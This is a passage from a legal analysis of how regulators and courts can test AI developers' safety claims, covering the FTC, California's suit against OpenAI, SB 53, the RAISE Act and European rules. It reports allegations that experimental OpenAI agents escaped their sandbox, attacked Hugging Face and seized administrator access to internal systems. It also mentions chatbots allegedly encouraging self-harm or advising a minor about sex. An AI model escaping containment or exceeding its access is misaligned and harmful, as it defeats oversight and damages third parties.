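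Those demands are consistent with several legal theories. The FTC might suspect that the companies said something false about their safeguards, that they lacked evidence for what they said, or that their conduct was unfair regardless of what they said. It has not publicly identified a statement it doubts, and it can issue a subpoena without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

Documents about safeguards could still include much of the evidence needed for a substantiation case, such as the dates of tests and any results a system card left out. But the public may never see these documents, because the FTC can close an investigation without filing a complaint.

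### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit concerns OpenAI's assurances about how it tests and monitors its experimental models, not refusal rates or jailbreak figures, so a victory for the state would not settle how much evidence those figures need.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* challenges several of OpenAI's assurances as misleading. OpenAI allegedly told the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and used sandboxes (isolated test environments) strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage. The claim of "constant oversight" is easier to check than the claim of "robust" monitoring, which might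 pass for loose praise, because any unmonitored period would contradict constant oversight.

The state's main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company.

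According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also describes later incidents, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of not setting up the continuous monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

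OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations in court. If the state can prove them, it will not need to argue that the claim about constant oversight lacked substantiation, because it could show that the claim was false.

California relies on two statutes. One is its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that legislators wrote it broadly to cover new forms of deception as well as familiar ones. The other is its public nuisance law. Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure and the public, and he could win on that theory without showing that OpenAI misled anyone.

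OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company's work since July includes publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. This response answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of deception. Other labs' difficulties do not show that OpenAI was entitled to promise constant oversight. Safeguards added after the attack cannot support a promise made before it, though they might persuade a judge to impose a milder order.

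The state already complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. In August, the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) had told the company to preserve all its material on the safety of its evaluations, including any internal recommendations for more human monitoring. It warned that a court could punish the company if it didn't.

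### Other states' suits over ChatGPT

Eight other states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, over ChatGPT itself. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about the chatbot's safety and failing to disclose known risks, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of self-harm. Pusateri pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. These suits are more relevant to the hospital than California's because they concern how a released product affects vulnerable people.

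Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and its demands include an order to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Florida contends that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. This is close to a reasonable-basis argument because it depends on what OpenAI knew at the time, but Florida also seems to object to the release itself, which the reasonable-basis rule does not cover.

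Some of the eight states go further and want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. A developer would then need proof before building such a model, even if it never claimed the model was safe.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The caption of California's complaint does not cite SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models. That law requires companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2026). It also prohibits developers of these models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and prohibits the large companies from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable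 under the circumstances.

Suppose Model M's developer claims that the model "resists misuse for weapons" but has never tested this. Even if the claim is true, the FTC could challenge it as unsubstantiated, while California, under SB 53, would have to argue that it misled people by implying that tests existed. The FTC itself reasons this way about deception, but a court might not read that reasoning into SB 53.

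If the model turns out to help attackers, the statement was false and the developer would need the exception. Its evidence would then matter, since it is hard to see how a confident claim about weapons could be reasonable without any testing. Proof is useful as a defense under SB 53, whereas the reasonable-basis rule requires it from the start.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much as the Illinois act does, so it does not cover most of Model M's other claims. It would not normally cover a false claim about how the model treats suicidal patients, for example.

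The law is better suited to checking whether a company followed its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not keeping its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. An outsider can investigate an accusation like this by comparing the written commitments with what the company did, without first deciding how much testing would have been enough.

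New York's RAISE Act will create a second, confidential record. According to Pao and colleagues, developers will have to send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. They will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California allows 15 days for critical incidents. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements in these submissions but, like SB 53, does not impose a general duty to hold proof before making a claim.

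For ordinary advertising, California has a rule closer to the FTC's. Section 17508 of its Business and Professions Code lets the attorney general and certain other officials, but not private plaintiffs, demand the evidence behind factual claims made to consumers. In a 2003 case against King Bio, a seller of homeopathic remedies, a California appeals court held that an advocacy group had the burden of proving the company's claims false. A patient who sued over Model M's 99% claim under the same law would face the same burden.

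### European and British rules on proof

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires member states to let courts or regulators demand evidence for a trader's factual claims when appropriate. If the trader supplies too little evidence or none, the court or regulator may treat the claim as inaccurate. The directive protects consumers, so it would not help the hospital as a buyer, but a separate directive on misleading advertising provides a similar power in cases between businesses.

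European and American rules differ on when the evidence must exist. If Model M's developer published its 99% figure in March and ran a sound test in April, it could use the April results to show a European court that the claim was accurate. In the United States, those results would come too late to serve as a reasonable basis for the March claim.

Britain's advertising code is stricter about timing, requiring advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The Advertising Standards Authority may treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. This is very close to *Pfizer*, although the code is the advertising industry's own and the authority cannot impose fines. It mostly relies on publicity, media companies refusing the advertisement, and referring advertisers who don't comply to officials who enforce consumer law. The code covers marketing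 on a company's own website, but a developer could argue, as in the United States, that a system card is not marketing.

| Rule | What the other side must establish | Could it reach a true claim that nobody had tested? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC's reasonable-basis rule | The developer lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim | Yes |
| SB 53 | The statement was materially false or misleading, and the exception does not apply | Only if it misled people about the testing |
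| EU directive on consumer practices | The developer did not supply adequate evidence when the authority demanded it | Yes, if there is still no adequate evidence by then |
| UK advertising code | The developer did not hold adequate evidence before publication | Yes |
| US securities fraud | The statement was false or misleading, the speaker knew or was reckless, and investors lost money because of it | Only if it misled investors about the testing |

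### What an FTC order can achieve

If the FTC did bring a case over Model M, the most likely result would be a consent order. The developer would admit nothing, but would agree to stop making the claim without proof and to keep records of its tests. Such orders usually last 20 years. They bind only the company that signs them, so a competitor could keep making the same claim until the FTC pursued that company too.

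The hospital would probably not get its money back. For decades, the FTC obtained refunds by suing in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to seek injunctions. But in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorize courts to order defendants to pay money. A lower court had ordered the defendants in that case, which concerned deceptive payday loans, to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC can still seek injunctions under Section 13(b) and refunds under other provisions.

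For an ordinary deceptive claim, the main alternative is much slower because the FTC has to win an administrative order, then go to court under Section 19 and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC could probably prove this against a developer that made up its 99% figure, but maybe not against one that honestly read too much into 500 prompts, even though that developer had violated the reasonable-basis rule.

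The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim either, unless the company already knew that the FTC had condemned the same practice in a litigated case. In 2023 the agency relied on this exception to warn almost 700 companies, many of them sellers of health products, that they could face penalties for unsupported claims. It could try sending similar notices to AI developers, but they would probably respond that they could not have learned how to test a language model from cases about headache pills.

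A company can face penalties once it breaks an order. The maximum, as set in 2025, is $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. If Model M's developer left a forbidden claim online for 30 days and a court counted one violation per day, the maximum would be about $1.6 million. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger total, but $1.6 million is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Such a company might care more about having to prove its future safety claims for 20 years.

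State penalties can be larger. Headwaters Wire reports that California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and an order to give up profits. The total can grow large because courts can count a great many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. State law may be a stronger deterrent than the FTC Act when a developer repeats a claim to thousands of customers.

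### When statements to investors conflict with safety records

Investors can recover money for losses on their shares, but they generally have to show intent or recklessness. The new reporting laws could make that easier to show. Pao and colleagues point to the Cruise robotaxi accident, after which Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention that it had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise also had to describe the accident to regulators, and the full account became public only after California suspended its permit. A court compared the two accounts and found that they differed enough to support allegations that Cruise knew its public account was false.

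The same could happen with a safety claim. Suppose Model M's developer reports to New York that a reliable jailbreak enabled a serious cyberattack, and a month later tells investors that the model is robust to jailbreaks. If the share price fell when the news came out, investors could cite the report as strong evidence that the developer knew the claim was false.

A less obvious conflict can arise when a public statement covers more than the record does. Pao and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who praises incident reporting for every system built on the company's models, when its transparency report describes a process for only one family of models. The advice to keep the two consistent is sound, but following it doesn't prove a claim, because a developer could repeat the same unsupported 99% figure in its card, regulatory filings and investor presentations.

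Securities suits over AI are still uncommon. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related class actions filed in 2025, up 7% from 2024. Even a successful suit would compensate shareholders, not the hospital or its patients.

### The FTC's draft statement on AI accuracy

All of these rules are weakest against a developer that says little about safety. The FTC's draft policy statement of July 2026, which concerns the accuracy and political neutrality of AI outputs, suggests one way to reach such a company. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC infers a promise of accurate, objective and useful answers partly from companies' marketing and partly from the basic appeal of AI as a tool for solving problems. A developer that secretly steered its model toward some other goal would break that promise, but errors caused by technical limitations generally would not.

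To avoid liability, the developer would have to disclose the other goal prominently enough to change what customers expect, and a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

Moriarty points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the same reasoning could apply far beyond politics. Users might also reasonably expect an AI company to keep their data secure, or to recommend products without favoring advertisers. By extension, a hospital might expect the developer of a chatbot sold for use with patients to have tested it on conversations about self-harm. The developer would then need a reasonable basis for that safety claim, even though it never wrote the claim down.

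The FTC has rejected a broad version of this idea. In *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers, FTC staff argued that merely selling a product implies a basic level of safety. The commissioners refused to call pure silence deceptive because they saw almost no limit to such a rule, although they found the company's silence unfair. Moriarty argues that the new draft has to rely on a similarly broad theory of implied claims because it does not use unfairness. The objection is weaker when a developer has described the product's intended use, because telling hospitals that Model M is suitable for psychiatric patients implies much more about safety than putting it on sale does.

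*ICLE Comments to the FTC on AI Suppression*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that deception requires a concrete claim that matters to customers, and that the FTC should look at what providers actually promise. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and others warn users that outputs may be wrong. A company accused of promising perfect accuracy could defend itself well by pointing to those warnings. They would do little to help Model M's developer, because a hospital that reads a general warning about mistakes would not learn that nobody tried to design an attack on the model.

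Critics also doubt the draft's suggestion that federal law overrides state AI laws that would require deception. Moriarty argues that a company could comply with both federal and state law by disclosing how state law had changed its model's answers. The center knows of no relevant state law that makes it impossible to obey both. If they are right, the draft is no obstacle to enforcing SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

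It is also unclear how willing the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is to challenge claims that a chatbot is safe. He dissented when the agency referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department, writing that the complaint relied on a misreading of Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public. Three states have accused Snap of calling its chatbot safe for young users when it gave a supposed 13-year-old advice about sex with an adult. Moriarty finds the dissent hard to reconcile with the draft, but the subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the agency under Ferguson is at least willing to investigate safety.

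The FTC took comments on the draft until July 31, 2026, and has apparently not adopted a final version. The International Center for Law & Economics expects courts to give such a statement little deference in any case. In a dispute, the FTC would still have to persuade a judge that reasonable customers inferred the implied claim from what the developer said or did.
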